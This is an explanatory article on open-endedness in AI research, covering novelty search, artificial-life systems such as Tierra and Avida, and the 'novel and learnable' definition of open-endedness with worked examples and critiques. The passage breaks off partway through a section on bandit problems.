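# Open-endedness in AI: novelty, learnability and the growth of complexity through competition

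## What is an open-ended system, and why is it hard to build one?

An open-ended system keeps producing new things and never settles on a final result. The standard example is biological evolution, which began with something like a single cell, has since produced photosynthesis, bird flight and the human brain, and shows no sign of stopping. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) adds human examples such as cities, languages, cultures and the Internet, which all appear to keep innovating in a similar way. Researchers call the things an open-ended system produces its artifacts, which can be organisms, programs, game strategies or research papers.

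Computer searches rarely behave like this. A program that looks for a good antenna shape or a short delivery route runs for a few hours or days, finds the best answer it can, and stops. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) compared life on Earth to a single run of an algorithm that has never finished, and judged that nobody had yet written a program with even a hint of the same inventiveness. Most people who had tried started from a simplified copy of evolution, and the puzzle is why these copies stop producing anything new when evolution has not.

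### Why an evolutionary algorithm stops

An evolutionary algorithm is a simplified copy of natural evolution. It keeps a population of candidate solutions and scores each one with a fitness function. Selection discards the low scorers and lets the high scorers reproduce. Mutation makes small random changes in the offspring, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the candidates are strings of eight binary digits, and the fitness of a string is the number of 1s in it. The program starts with eight random strings, which contain four 1s on average. In each generation it scores all eight, discards the worst four, and makes two copies of each survivor. Each digit in a copy has a 1 per cent chance of flipping. Now and then a flip turns a 0 into a 1, and the improved string outscores its relatives and spreads. After a few dozen generations, the population usually consists almost entirely of 11111111.

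At that point the search has converged, partly because the population has lost its variety. Ignoring mutation, a string that beats all the others has two copies in the next generation, four in the one after that and eight in the third, so one lineage replaces all the others in three rounds of selection. The other reason is that no string scores higher than 11111111. Any mutation lowers the score, so selection removes the mutant. This result would satisfy an engineer who wanted that string, but not someone hoping the search would produce something as complex as a giraffe.

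Convergence matters more because the population doesn't always end up at the best answer. Changing the score of a single string is enough to prevent that. Suppose 00000000 now scores 9, one more than 11111111, and all other scores stay the same. The population still climbs towards 11111111, because each extra 1 raises the score. Getting from there to 00000000 takes eight flips, and the score drops one point at a time from 8 to 1 before it jumps to 9. Selection eliminates the intermediate strings that would have to be the ancestors of 00000000, and the chance that all eight digits flip in one copy is one in 10^16.

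Researchers call it deception when progress on the stated objective leads away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate it with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer must first push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley use the term "stepping stones" for intermediate forms that make a later and better one reachable. They criticize objectives because a score for closeness to the goal often gives these stepping stones no credit. As a rule of thumb, they expect the problem to get worse as the goal gets more ambitious.

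Engineers already had remedies for deception. Some algorithms protect variety by making similar candidates compete mainly with each other. Others break the task into a series of easier tasks of increasing difficulty, which works only if somebody already knows what the intermediate tasks should be. Researchers disagree about how common deception is. Lehman and Stanley cite some who thought its importance was exaggerated and one who concluded that every challenging problem contains some deception.

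### Searching for novelty

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then computer scientists at the University of Central Florida, proposed a drastic alternative in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008): drop the objective altogether. Their algorithm, novelty search, keeps the population, the mutation and the selection, but replaces the fitness score with a measure of how much a candidate's behaviour differs from behaviour the search has already seen. For a candidate x the score is

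ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k candidates whose behaviour is closest to that of x, and dist is a measure of difference that the programmer picks for the task. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. A candidate in a crowded region of behaviours scores low and one in an empty region scores high. The archive prevents the search from circling back and collecting credit twice for the same discovery. Novelty here means simply distance from earlier behaviours.

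Lehman and Stanley had two reasons to expect that a search for new behaviours would not wander forever. First, many different programs produce the same behaviour, so the space of behaviours is far smaller than the space of programs. Second, NEAT, their method for evolving neural networks, starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections by mutation, so simple behaviours tend to come first. For example, a two-legged robot can fall over in a limited number of ways, and once the search has found them all, the next new behaviour is to stay upright for a while.

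They tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest walls and four that indicated the direction of the goal, and a neural network converted the readings into turning and forward motion. The robot had 400 time steps to reach the goal. Fitness-based search rewarded a robot for finishing close to the goal, novelty search rewarded it for finishing where few others had, and a control assigned scores at random. Everything else was identical, with a population of 250, k set to 15, and up to 250,000 evaluations in a run. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal, and in the harder one a robot had to move through areas of much lower fitness to succeed.

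| | Novelty search | Fitness-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze: runs that solved it | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze: average evaluations needed | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze: runs that solved it | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the hard maze, fitness-based search, which aims at the goal, worked no better than selecting parents at random, while novelty search, which ignores the goal, worked almost every time. On the medium maze, novelty search found networks with about 25 connections on average, compared with about 67 for fitness-based search.

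The last row of the table adds an important qualification. With two outer walls gone, a robot could earn novelty by rolling into empty space in a slightly different direction from its predecessors, without learning anything about walls. The advantage of novelty search shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The results also depend on how behaviour is measured. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its fitness score, robots at equal distances from the goal counted as the same even if they were in opposite parts of the maze, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Recording 200 positions along the robot's path did no significant harm. The experiment shows that a sensible-looking objective can be useless, but because the mazes were designed to be deceptive, it doesn't show how often that happens in other problems. The maze is harder to dismiss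 as a special case because, in a second experiment in the same work, novelty search evolved two-legged walkers that went significantly further than those selected for distance.

Novelty search does not produce an endless process either. A maze contains a limited number of places, and after the robots have visited them all, the only novelty left is in increasingly jittery ways of moving. Stanley and colleagues expected every method of this kind to stop producing anything interesting within days, because the space of possibilities is fixed at the start. Evolution on Earth expands its own space of possibilities. Trees were one solution to the problem of staying alive, and once they existed, animals could live by eating leaves from high branches, which made giraffes possible. On this view, an open-ended system has to generate new problems as well as new solutions, and programmers do not know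 how to write the part that generates new problems.

### From artificial worlds to a grand challenge

The ambition to build an open-ended system is older than novelty search and comes from artificial life, a field that studies life by building lifelike systems in software, hardware or chemistry. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) follows the philosopher Mark Bedau in tracing the phrase "open-ended evolution" to the work of Kristian Lindgren and Thomas Ray in the 1990s. Lindgren studied a population of strategies for a repeated game. A mutation could occasionally give a strategy a longer memory of past moves, which gave the strategies room to become more sophisticated, according to the introduction published by SFI Press.

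In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Ray (1991) proposed defining a system as alive if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. Ordinary simulations failed this test because the programmer had fixed the genes and the fitness function beforehand, so the organisms could not "invent their own fitness functions".

Ray's system, Tierra, is a simulated computer whose memory fills with self-copying programs. They compete for processor time and memory, which stand in for energy and space. Random bit flips mutate the programs, a routine called the reaper deletes some when memory runs short, and there is no goal beyond survival. A single ancestor of 80 instructions gave rise to parasites of 45 instructions, which used their neighbours' code to copy themselves. Hosts then evolved resistance, and later parasites evolved to overcome it.

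In longer runs, Tierra evolved at an uneven pace. Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, described communities whose genome sizes stayed in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to roughly 400 to 800 within another million or two instructions. When Ray wrote, no community had moved on to a substantially larger range. Tim Taylor, a researcher in artificial life, wrote in *Creativity in Evolution* that Tierra's inventions were also limited in kind, being either ecological tricks such as parasitism or ways of making the code more efficient.

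Avida, a successor to Tierra, places self-copying programs on a grid, where a new copy can replace only a close neighbour. It gives extra running time to programs that perform computations the experimenter has chosen. Adami and Brown explain in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* that a successful program in Tierra can quickly displace programs everywhere, so the population becomes uniform and can get stuck, much as the eight-digit strings do. On Avida's grid, success spreads slowly, so several lines of development survive side by side.

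Avida also supplied some of the most direct evidence that stepping stones exist. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) rewarded programs for performing nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In all 23, the parent of the first program to perform EQU could already perform at least four simpler functions, though no particular one of these was essential. In the population the team examined most closely, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU had destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, and only two individuals carried it. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program lost the function. They found the same dependence on a harmful preceding mutation in three of the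 23 populations, so evolution does sometimes take a backward step like the one in the finger trap, though not usually.

Bedau wanted a way to tell whether any of these worlds was open-ended, and in the early 1990s he began to develop a set of measurements called activity statistics. Alastair Channon's world Geb eventually passed the strictest version of the test. The result satisfied few people, because observers could see creatures learning to chase one another but nothing like the history of life. By 2017 Stanley and colleagues thought too few people were working on the problem. They wrote their essay to recruit newcomers from any background, including philosophy and art, and presented open-endedness as a grand challenge on the scale of AI itself. They hoped that a working open-ended algorithm would supply endless new designs, music, art and game worlds. They argued that it might also be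 a path to general AI, since human intelligence was one of the many things that evolution had produced.

### Novelty, complexity and adaptation

People who agreed that Geb fell short did not always agree on what it lacked, because "open-ended" had at least three meanings. Soros and colleagues quote definitions of each kind. Taylor's 1999 definition is based on endless novelty, and describes a system whose components continue to evolve new forms. In 2008, Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues required that complexity be able to increase indefinitely. Bedau's 1998 definition concerns adaptation, and requires organisms to keep finding new kinds of responses to new kinds of challenges and opportunities.

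Endless novelty is the easiest of the three to achieve and can be worthless. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, discuss a very simple model by Arend Hintze that endlessly generates new entities that are all different but statistically much the same. Packard and colleagues therefore ask for "interesting" new entities, and concede that the word is vague and subjective.

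*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) formalizes endless growth in complexity as the requirement that for every time t there is a later time t′ at which the system is more complex than it was at t. Whether a system meets this requirement depends on how complexity is measured. If random strings count as complex, a program that prints longer and longer random strings qualifies, and some of the paper's results require a measure that rates random numbers as simple. Complexity can also grow without adaptation. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the most complex organisms became more complex by drift, since no cell can be simpler than the minimum needed to reproduce and random change therefore has room to spread only toward greater complexity.

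Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024), in *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, measured novelty, complexity and adaptation in the same digital population. Their programs act as cells and can form multicellular groups, and they developed ten distinct body forms over the run. To measure complexity, the team counted the instructions in a genome that affected fitness. To measure adaptation, they divided the run into 101 three-hour stretches and had the most common genome at the end of each stretch compete against the population from the stretch before. One new form clearly put its bearers at a disadvantage when it first appeared. Another appeared as the count of useful instructions fell from more than 30 to fewer than 10, yet a later specimen of that form still won its competitions decisively. The team picked this population out of 40 for its unusual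 shape, so the study doesn't show how often one of the three properties increases without the others.

As *TerraLingua* (2026) points out, the disagreement persists because most definitions require the researcher to say in advance which entities and dimensions to watch, while an open-ended system produces novelty along dimensions nobody anticipated. One way around this is to define open-endedness relative to an observer who watches the system's artifacts appear and tries to predict the next ones. A group of AI researchers proposed such a definition in 2024, requiring the artifacts to be both novel and learnable to the observer. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) discusses their proposal but maintains that no rigorous definition exists.

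## What does "novel and learnable" mean exactly?

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, illustrates its definition with a lab that publishes papers and a student at another lab who reads them. The student finds the work novel if, judged by what the student knows today, there is always a more surprising paper further on. Someone who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and present-day particle physics harder still. The work is learnable if reading the earlier papers makes the later ones easier to predict. Lisa Soros had put the same idea less formally, saying that an observer of an open-ended system will be surprised, but "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

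### The two conditions

The formal definition numbers the artifacts in the order the system produces them. The observer has a statistical model that predicts later artifacts from those seen so far, and a loss function that measures how wrong a prediction is. The loss for predicting artifact T after seeing the first t is ℓ(t, T). If the artifacts are partly random, the definition uses the expected loss E[ℓ(t, T)], the average over many identical copies of the system.

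The system is novel if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means that if the observer stops learning at any time t, every later artifact T is followed by another, T′, that the observer would predict even less well. The loss may fall for a while in between, as long as a harder artifact eventually appears. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) makes the freezing explicit by writing the condition in terms of a fixed "predictive state". The economist George Shackle had a similar idea in 1949, which he called potential surprise. It is how surprised someone would be by an outcome if, when it happened, they still saw the world as they do now.

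The system is learnable if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability holds the artifact fixed and varies how much of the history the observer has seen. For any artifact T, an observer who has seen more must predict it better than one who has seen less. This is strict, because every additional artifact must help predict every later one. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker, more practical version, in which the prediction loss may occasionally rise with a longer history, as long as the probability of a rise stays below some small number δ.

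Other researchers have used the definition. *ROTATE* (2025), for example, restates both conditions to present a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners as an open-ended system. But *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* rejects the definition, arguing that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without getting better at its task.

### An example with blocks

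Suppose that each artifact is a row of blocks. Artifact 1 is block 1, artifact 2 consists of blocks 1 and 2, and artifact T consists of blocks 1 to T. The observer has to describe each artifact in binary digits, and the loss is the number of bits this takes. A block the observer has already seen costs 1 bit and an unseen one costs 5. (An efficient code spends log₂(1/p) bits on something to which the observer gave probability p, so these costs correspond to probabilities of 1/2 and 1/32.)

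After t artifacts the observer knows blocks 1 to t. Artifact T then contains t known blocks and T − t unknown ones, so

ℓ(t, T) = t + 5(T − t) = 5T − 4t

| Artifacts seen | Loss for artifact 2 | Loss for artifact 3 | Loss for artifact 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| t = 2 | – | 7 | 12 |
| t = 3 | – | – | 8 |

Novelty is visible along each row: an observer who stops learning after one artifact needs 6 bits for artifact 2, 11 for artifact 3 and 16 for artifact 4, and the number keeps rising by 5 bits per artifact forever. Learnability is visible down each column: artifact 4 takes 16 bits after one artifact, 12 after two and 8 after three. Both patterns follow from the formula for all values of t and T, so the system is open-ended for this observer. If the observer never stops learning, the next artifact takes 6, 7 and then 8 bits because the rows of blocks keep getting longer,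 but neither condition requires this increase.

Now suppose that the blocks stay the same but the observer can remember only two of them. After the second artifact, the observer recognizes two blocks in every later artifact, and the rest look new. The loss becomes 2 + 5(T − 2) = 5T − 8, which no longer depends on t. Artifact 4 costs 16 bits after one artifact, 12 after two and 12 after three. Seeing the third artifact doesn't reduce the loss, so the sequence isn't learnable. It is still novel, because 5T − 8 keeps growing with T.

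### Televisions, aircraft and the observer

A television that shows only random noise never repeats a picture, so a definition based on difference alone might count it as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues use this example to show why their definition does not. The observer can learn how often each shade occurs, but after that the remaining uncertainty is pure chance, and picture 1,000 has the same expected loss as picture 10. The noise fails the novelty condition even before the observer has learned anything, because every future picture comes from the same distribution and so has the same expected loss under the observer's current model.

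If somebody with a remote control periodically switches the noisy television to a new, arbitrary distribution, each change of channel can surprise the observer, so novelty is possible. But the earlier channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history doesn't generally reduce the loss, and the process isn't learnable. A 2023 definition by Olivier Sigaud and colleagues also relied on an observer, but required only that the process keep generating tokens that are new to the observer. Hughes and colleagues consider their own version more precise because it defines "new" as unpredictable to a model that has learned from the history, and can therefore exclude white noise.

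The same system can also be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Their example is a system that designs aircraft, which would be open-ended for an aerospace engineering student but not for a mouse or a superintelligent alien. The student finds the designs surprising and can learn from them. The mouse might find every design novel, but it can't grasp the principles behind them. The alien, with its vast knowledge of the subject, could analyse the designs easily but might not be surprised by them.

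AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, is a more realistic case. An oracle that knew perfect play in Go, and judged each version of AlphaZero by its win rate against perfect play, would never find a version novel. AlphaZero's play does surprise an average human player, and earlier in training than it surprises an expert, but at some point the average player can no longer work out how to learn anything from such unusual moves. Hughes and colleagues write that a system stays open-ended only while it can "educate" its observers.

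An observer's computing power matters as well as its knowledge. The rules of Go and AlphaZero's training algorithm are both short, so an observer with unlimited computing power could reproduce the training and find nothing surprising in the result. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that classical information theory seems to imply that AlphaZero has learned almost nothing, although it plays at a superhuman level. They propose a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure an observer with a limited computing budget can extract from data. It excludes content that looks random to that observer. A rough way to estimate it is to train a neural network on the data and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss.

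Hughes and colleagues argue that whether a system is open-ended becomes an objective question once the observer is fixed, because one can then measure how well that observer predicts the system. They leave open whether all reasonable observers would eventually agree. In principle they allow any observer, since evolution does not work for a human audience, but in practice they give priority to humans. An AI with a better memory than ours might still judge its own output open-ended long after people could no longer follow it.

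### What counts as interesting, and for how long

In the formal definition, the loss function takes the place of the word "interesting", which Packard and colleagues conceded was vague. The loss function determines which features of an artifact the observer tries to predict. A student who reads a lab's papers, for example, usually ignores the font and pays attention to the methods. In the block example, an observer who cared only about the number of blocks would soon predict it perfectly, and so would not find the system novel.

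The observer has to choose the loss function in advance, without knowledge of the system, and must treat predictions and artifacts the same way. Otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts, make up a novel and learnable sequence, and credit the system with that sequence.

The quantifiers run over an endless sequence, which no real observer can watch. Hughes and colleagues therefore introduce a time horizon τ. A system is finitely open-ended with horizon τ if the conditions hold for t and T below τ, and infinitely open-ended if they hold however large τ becomes. The observer who remembers two blocks finds the blocks open-ended only up to artifact 3. Hughes and colleagues estimate the horizon of AdA, an agent that trains on a huge collection of simulated tasks, at about a month, because its novelty then begins to level off.

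An observer's memory can also limit how long a system stays open-ended. Suppose a person reads Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order of increasing complexity. Every so often an article is more surprising than any before it, and knowing one subject helps with the next. Eventually the reader starts to forget. Somebody who no longer remembers what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder, so the longer reading history has stopped helping. In a small field such as elliptic curve cryptography, novelty runs out before learnability does, because the reader comes to understand every article. People can still make new discoveries in the field by reasoning and experiment.

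### Why AlphaGo qualifies and a fixed dataset does not

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In Hughes and colleagues' analysis, its artifacts are the successive policies, or playing strategies, that it produced during training. They count these policies as novel to human experts because the later ones win with moves that professionals would hardly ever play, and as learnable because people can study AlphaGo's play and do better against it. Yet AlphaGo keeps finding policies that beat even a person who has learned from the earlier ones.

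For learnability they cite *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which used another superhuman Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves by professional players. Move quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Players also began to depart from previously recorded sequences earlier in their games. Memorized computer moves can't explain the whole improvement, because moves that differed from the program's choice also improved, as did moves 21 to 50, when players almost always face a position they have never seen. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI was the cause. *Computers and chess masters* provides better evidence from a natural experiment, in which Korean Army players without access to an open-source Go program did not improve significantly, while their peers with access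 did.

Chess provides a more direct test. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internal representations for chess concepts and applied two filters that resemble the definition. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, and if patterns from AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than patterns from human games. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved 13 of 52 puzzles based on these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they solved 24 of 51 new puzzles of the same kinds, and each of the four improved. Schut and colleagues regard this as a proof of concept, since the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and the examples may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves.

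These studies are strong evidence that human experts can learn from self-taught programs, but they don't quite test the formal condition. Shin and colleagues measured the quality of human moves rather than results against AlphaGo, and nobody in either study tried to predict a program's later policies from its earlier ones.

AlphaGo is narrow, whether or not it counts as a learnable system. The rules of Go keep the search manageable, and people can understand the results largely because they invented the game. Self-play of this kind cannot by itself produce a scientific discovery that combines ideas from several fields. Even so, *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare example of machine discoveries shaping how people solve problems.

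Foundation models, such as large language models, have the breadth that AlphaGo lacks. Hughes and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the models of 2024 were not open-ended for any observer able to model their training data. Developers train such a model on a fixed dataset, whose patterns must be learnable because the model learned them. An observer who learns them too will eventually be surprised only by randomness, as with the noisy television. People may not notice, because the dataset covers far more than anyone can remember.

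The paper identifies two gaps in this argument. Developers periodically retrain models on new data, some of which comes from the models' own interactions with people, so the dataset isn't entirely fixed. A model's output also depends on the text in its context, which could in principle let it keep recombining ideas, given some outside check on whether the results are valid. The negative conclusion therefore applies to a model that learns once from a fixed dataset, but doesn't settle whether a larger system containing such a model could be open-ended.

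### Learning as compression

The block example measured loss in bits, and Hughes and colleagues also offer a version of their definition entirely in those terms. Let Cₜ(X) be the string of bits with which an observer who has seen t artifacts encodes artifact X, and let |Cₜ(X)| be its length. The two conditions become

Novelty: ∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: |Cₜ(X_T′)| > |Cₜ(X_T)|

Learnability: ∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: |Cₜ′(X_T)| < |Cₜ(X_T)|

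An observer who stops learning will always meet a later artifact that takes more bits to describe, while one who keeps learning finds patterns that shorten the description of any given artifact. They conjecture that this version is equivalent to the original under suitable conditions, but don't prove it. They also allow codes that lose some detail, so for each t and T one can plot the fewest bits needed against the error the observer tolerates. Novelty means the curve rises for later artifacts, and learnability means it drops as the history grows. They leave open whether this should hold at every level of error or only on average. Compression may also explain why human technology has stayed open-ended for us so far, since people keep condensing what they know into forms that their collective memory can hold.

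The link between compression and interest is much older than this definition. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) brought together work going back to 1990 on artificial agents that explore out of curiosity. Such an agent stores everything it has observed and keeps trying to compress it further. Each improvement earns a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. Newton's law of gravity saves many bits because one short formula replaces separate descriptions of many falling objects.

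Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer if the observer can describe it briefly, and interesting while the description is still getting shorter:

I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

Here D is the data, O(t) is the observer's state at time t, B is beauty in the sense of compressibility, and I is interestingness. A dark room is boring because an observer can already compress it almost completely, and white noise is boring because nobody can compress it. The best song to choose is an unfamiliar one with a pattern the listener can soon pick up, and after ten plays it will be boring too. Schmidhuber's 1990 system rewarded an agent for the size of its prediction errors, which would draw it towards noise. In 1991 he changed the reward to the improvement in the agent's predictions.

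The blocks show how closely the two ideas fit. For the observer with a good memory, each new block seen shortens the encoding of every later artifact by 4 bits. For the observer who remembers only two blocks, this saving drops to zero after the second artifact. Later artifacts are still surprising, since artifact 4 takes 12 bits to encode, but they are no longer interesting. However, compression progress is a reward an agent gets at a particular moment, and it may run out. Under the 2024 definition, open-endedness is a property of the whole sequence, and a system has it only if learnable surprises never run out.

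An agent looking for a continuing supply of novel, learnable material can measure its progress only after spending the computing time to learn. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) argue that a useful measure of interest must predict future progress. They proved, within a mathematical model of data compression, that expected progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough. Experiments with three simple kinds of universal computer confirmed the trend. Their argument implies that an agent should lose interest in material that has yielded nothing new for a while.

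### A creator rewarded for what an appraiser learns

One way to act on these ideas is to put an observer inside the system and use its learning to guide what the system makes. Ren (2026), in *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable*, did this with two neural networks, a Creator that generates images and an Appraiser that learns from them. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Creator generates a candidate image.
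2. The Appraiser, in its initial state, measures its loss on the image, L_before.
3. The Appraiser takes a few learning steps on that image alone and measures its loss again, L_after.
4. The program adjusts the Creator's input to increase the reward, R = L_before − L_after.

The program can calculate how a small change to the image would affect the amount the Appraiser learns, so it doesn't have to find better images by trial and error.

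In the first experiment, the Creator was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images step by step. Ren had trained it on handwritten digits. The Appraiser tried to reconstruct each image from a compact summary. The simple difference in loss was a poor reward because very noisy images start with such a high loss that it has a lot of room to fall. Ren therefore multiplied the difference by two factors, one favouring a moderate loss at the start and the other a low loss at the end. With this reward, the Creator produced shapes that resembled letters from an unknown script. A rival method that only pushed images away from the known digits produced unfamiliar images that the Appraiser could hardly learn.

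Ren also checked whether the improvement term adds anything beyond unfamiliarity. Korean characters can have the same initial loss as digits partly covered in noise, so a score based on that loss alone can't separate them. The improvement term can, because the Appraiser learns the characters much better. Among images with similar initial losses, the rank correlation with the full reward was 0.89 for the improvement term and −0.10 for the factor based on initial loss. Separating the characters from the noisy digits is the more convincing result, because part of the 0.89 comes automatically from improvement being a factor in the full reward.

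The second experiment used Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text prompts. The Appraiser was based on CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, and it learned by adjusting a small add-on to CLIP's text side. A number called the rank limited how much the add-on could change. The prompt "a photo of a daisy" now produced flowers with petals that dissolved into ink strokes. To measure how unusual such images were, Ren generated 1,000 ordinary images for each of 20 prompts and calculated how far each new image was from the nearest ordinary one. A separate AI model checked whether the subject of the prompt was still recognizable, and the distances below include only images that passed.

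| Method | Images with a recognizable subject | Median distance from ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Stable Diffusion | 96% | 0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion with weaker guidance from the prompt | 64% | 0.47 |
| Creator and Appraiser, rank 4 | 62% | 0.41 |
| ProCreate, which pushes images away from examples | 28% | 0.58 |
| Creator and Appraiser, rank 8 | 27% | 0.53 |

Images made at rank 8 were a median of 4.6 times as far from the ordinary images as the ordinary images were from each other, but nearly three-quarters of the rank-8 images no longer showed their subject. Simpler methods did at least as well on both measures. Ren reports that the simpler methods often produced blurry or flat images, while the new method's images varied in colour, texture and composition. No human judges took part, so it is unknown whether people would find the new method's images more creative.

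The experiment also leaves out the sequence that the 2024 definition is about. Ren resets the Appraiser before every candidate, so what it learns from one image doesn't affect how it rates the next, and the Creator could earn the same reward repeatedly for the same surprise. As future work, Ren proposes an Appraiser that remembers earlier creations.

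## Does the definition pick out the right systems?

The definition that Hughes and colleagues proposed excludes white noise, but noise that accumulates is a harder case. In a random walk, each artifact is a number equal to the previous number plus a random step:

Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + εₜ₊₁

The steps are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose the observer knows this rule and measures loss by the squared error. After t artifacts, the observer has to predict artifact T. Future steps average out to zero, so the best prediction is the last value seen, Xₜ. The error is then the sum of the T − t steps in between, and because the variances of independent steps add up,

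E[ℓ(t, T)] = T − t

For an observer at any fixed t, this loss grows with T, so the walk is novel. For any given artifact T, the loss falls as t grows, so the walk is learnable. An observer who has seen 10 values has an expected loss of 10 for artifact 20 and 90 for artifact 100, and seeing five more values cuts the loss for artifact 20 to 5. Both conditions hold however long the walk continues, yet it produces nothing of interest. The observer knew the rule from the beginning, and each new value only reduces the number of steps left to forecast. The walk still meets both conditions if the loss is measured in bits, because the expected number of bits needed to state the position to a fixed precision also rises with T − t.

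The artifacts don't even have to be new. Suppose a lamp has a 10 per cent chance each second of switching on or off. The best guess about its future state is its present one, and the chance that this guess is wrong is 10 per cent one second ahead, 18 per cent two seconds ahead and 24.4 per cent three seconds ahead. The chance of error climbs towards 50 per cent without reaching it, so there is always a later state that is harder to predict, and watching the lamp for longer always improves the prediction of a given later state. The lamp is therefore open-ended under the definition, although it has only two states.

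The rows of blocks in the previous section have the same weakness. Their loss is 5T − 4t whether someone designed each block to build on the last or drew it at random from 32 patterns. In either case artifact T contains everything that came before, so a longer history lowers the loss even when the blocks are random.

### Subtracting what nobody could learn

Hughes and colleagues can reply that they never meant to count pure chance. When discussing the noisy television, they write that the expectation in their formula collapses this "aleatoric uncertainty". But averaging still leaves the average contribution of chance in the loss. That contribution is the same for every picture on the television, but it keeps growing for the walk.

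The remedy is to subtract it. Let L*(t, T) be the smallest expected loss that anyone could achieve after seeing t artifacts, even with full knowledge of how the process works. The two conditions then apply only to the excess:

D(t, T) = E[ℓ(t, T)] − L*(t, T)

Nobody can beat T − t on the random walk, so D is 0 for every t and T. Novelty would require 0 to be greater than 0, so the walk fails the novelty condition, as does the lamp. For the blocks, the result now depends on where they come from. The 5 bits for an unseen block count if the blocks follow a rule that the observer could work out, but drop out if the blocks are drawn at random.

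This correction is hard to apply, because calculating L* takes full knowledge of the process, and nobody has that for evolution or science. It also leaves a loophole. Suppose the observer doesn't know whether the walk tends to drift up or down, and estimates the drift from the average step so far. After t values the observer has seen t − 1 steps, and the estimate has a variance of 1/(t − 1). The T − t steps ahead multiply any error in the drift, so

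D(t, T) = (T − t)² / (t − 1)

After the observer has seen two values, the excess loss is 1 for artifact 3, 4 for artifact 4 and 9 for artifact 5. The excess loss for artifact 5 falls to 2 after three values and to 1/3 after four. Novelty and learnability therefore both hold again, although the observer has only one number to learn, the drift. The corrected definition excludes the walk for observers who already know the drift, but not for those still estimating it.

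Another approach classifies new artifacts by the kind of change they represent. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes a scheme by Banzhaf and colleagues with three levels. Variation is change that the existing model of a system already covers, innovation changes the model, and transformation changes the metamodel, the concepts from which people build such models. Only a system that keeps producing innovation and transformation counts as open-ended. The random walk produces only variation, because one model with one unknown number covers every value it will ever take. The scheme's weakness is that somebody has to choose the model, and a model broad enough to cover every possible genome would classify much of evolution as variation.

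### New strategies that achieve nothing

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Yifan Zhu and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford University object that novel and learnable policies need not be any better. This objection applies to a program whose strategies drift like the random walk. Their own definition therefore ties open-endedness to reward and requires that an agent never run out of useful things to learn.

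They work with bandit problems, which are named after slot machines. In each round the agent picks an action, called an arm, and receives a reward. The reward depends on the arm, on chance and on θ, which stands for facts about the environment that the agent doesn't know. The choice affects later rounds only through what the agent learns from it.

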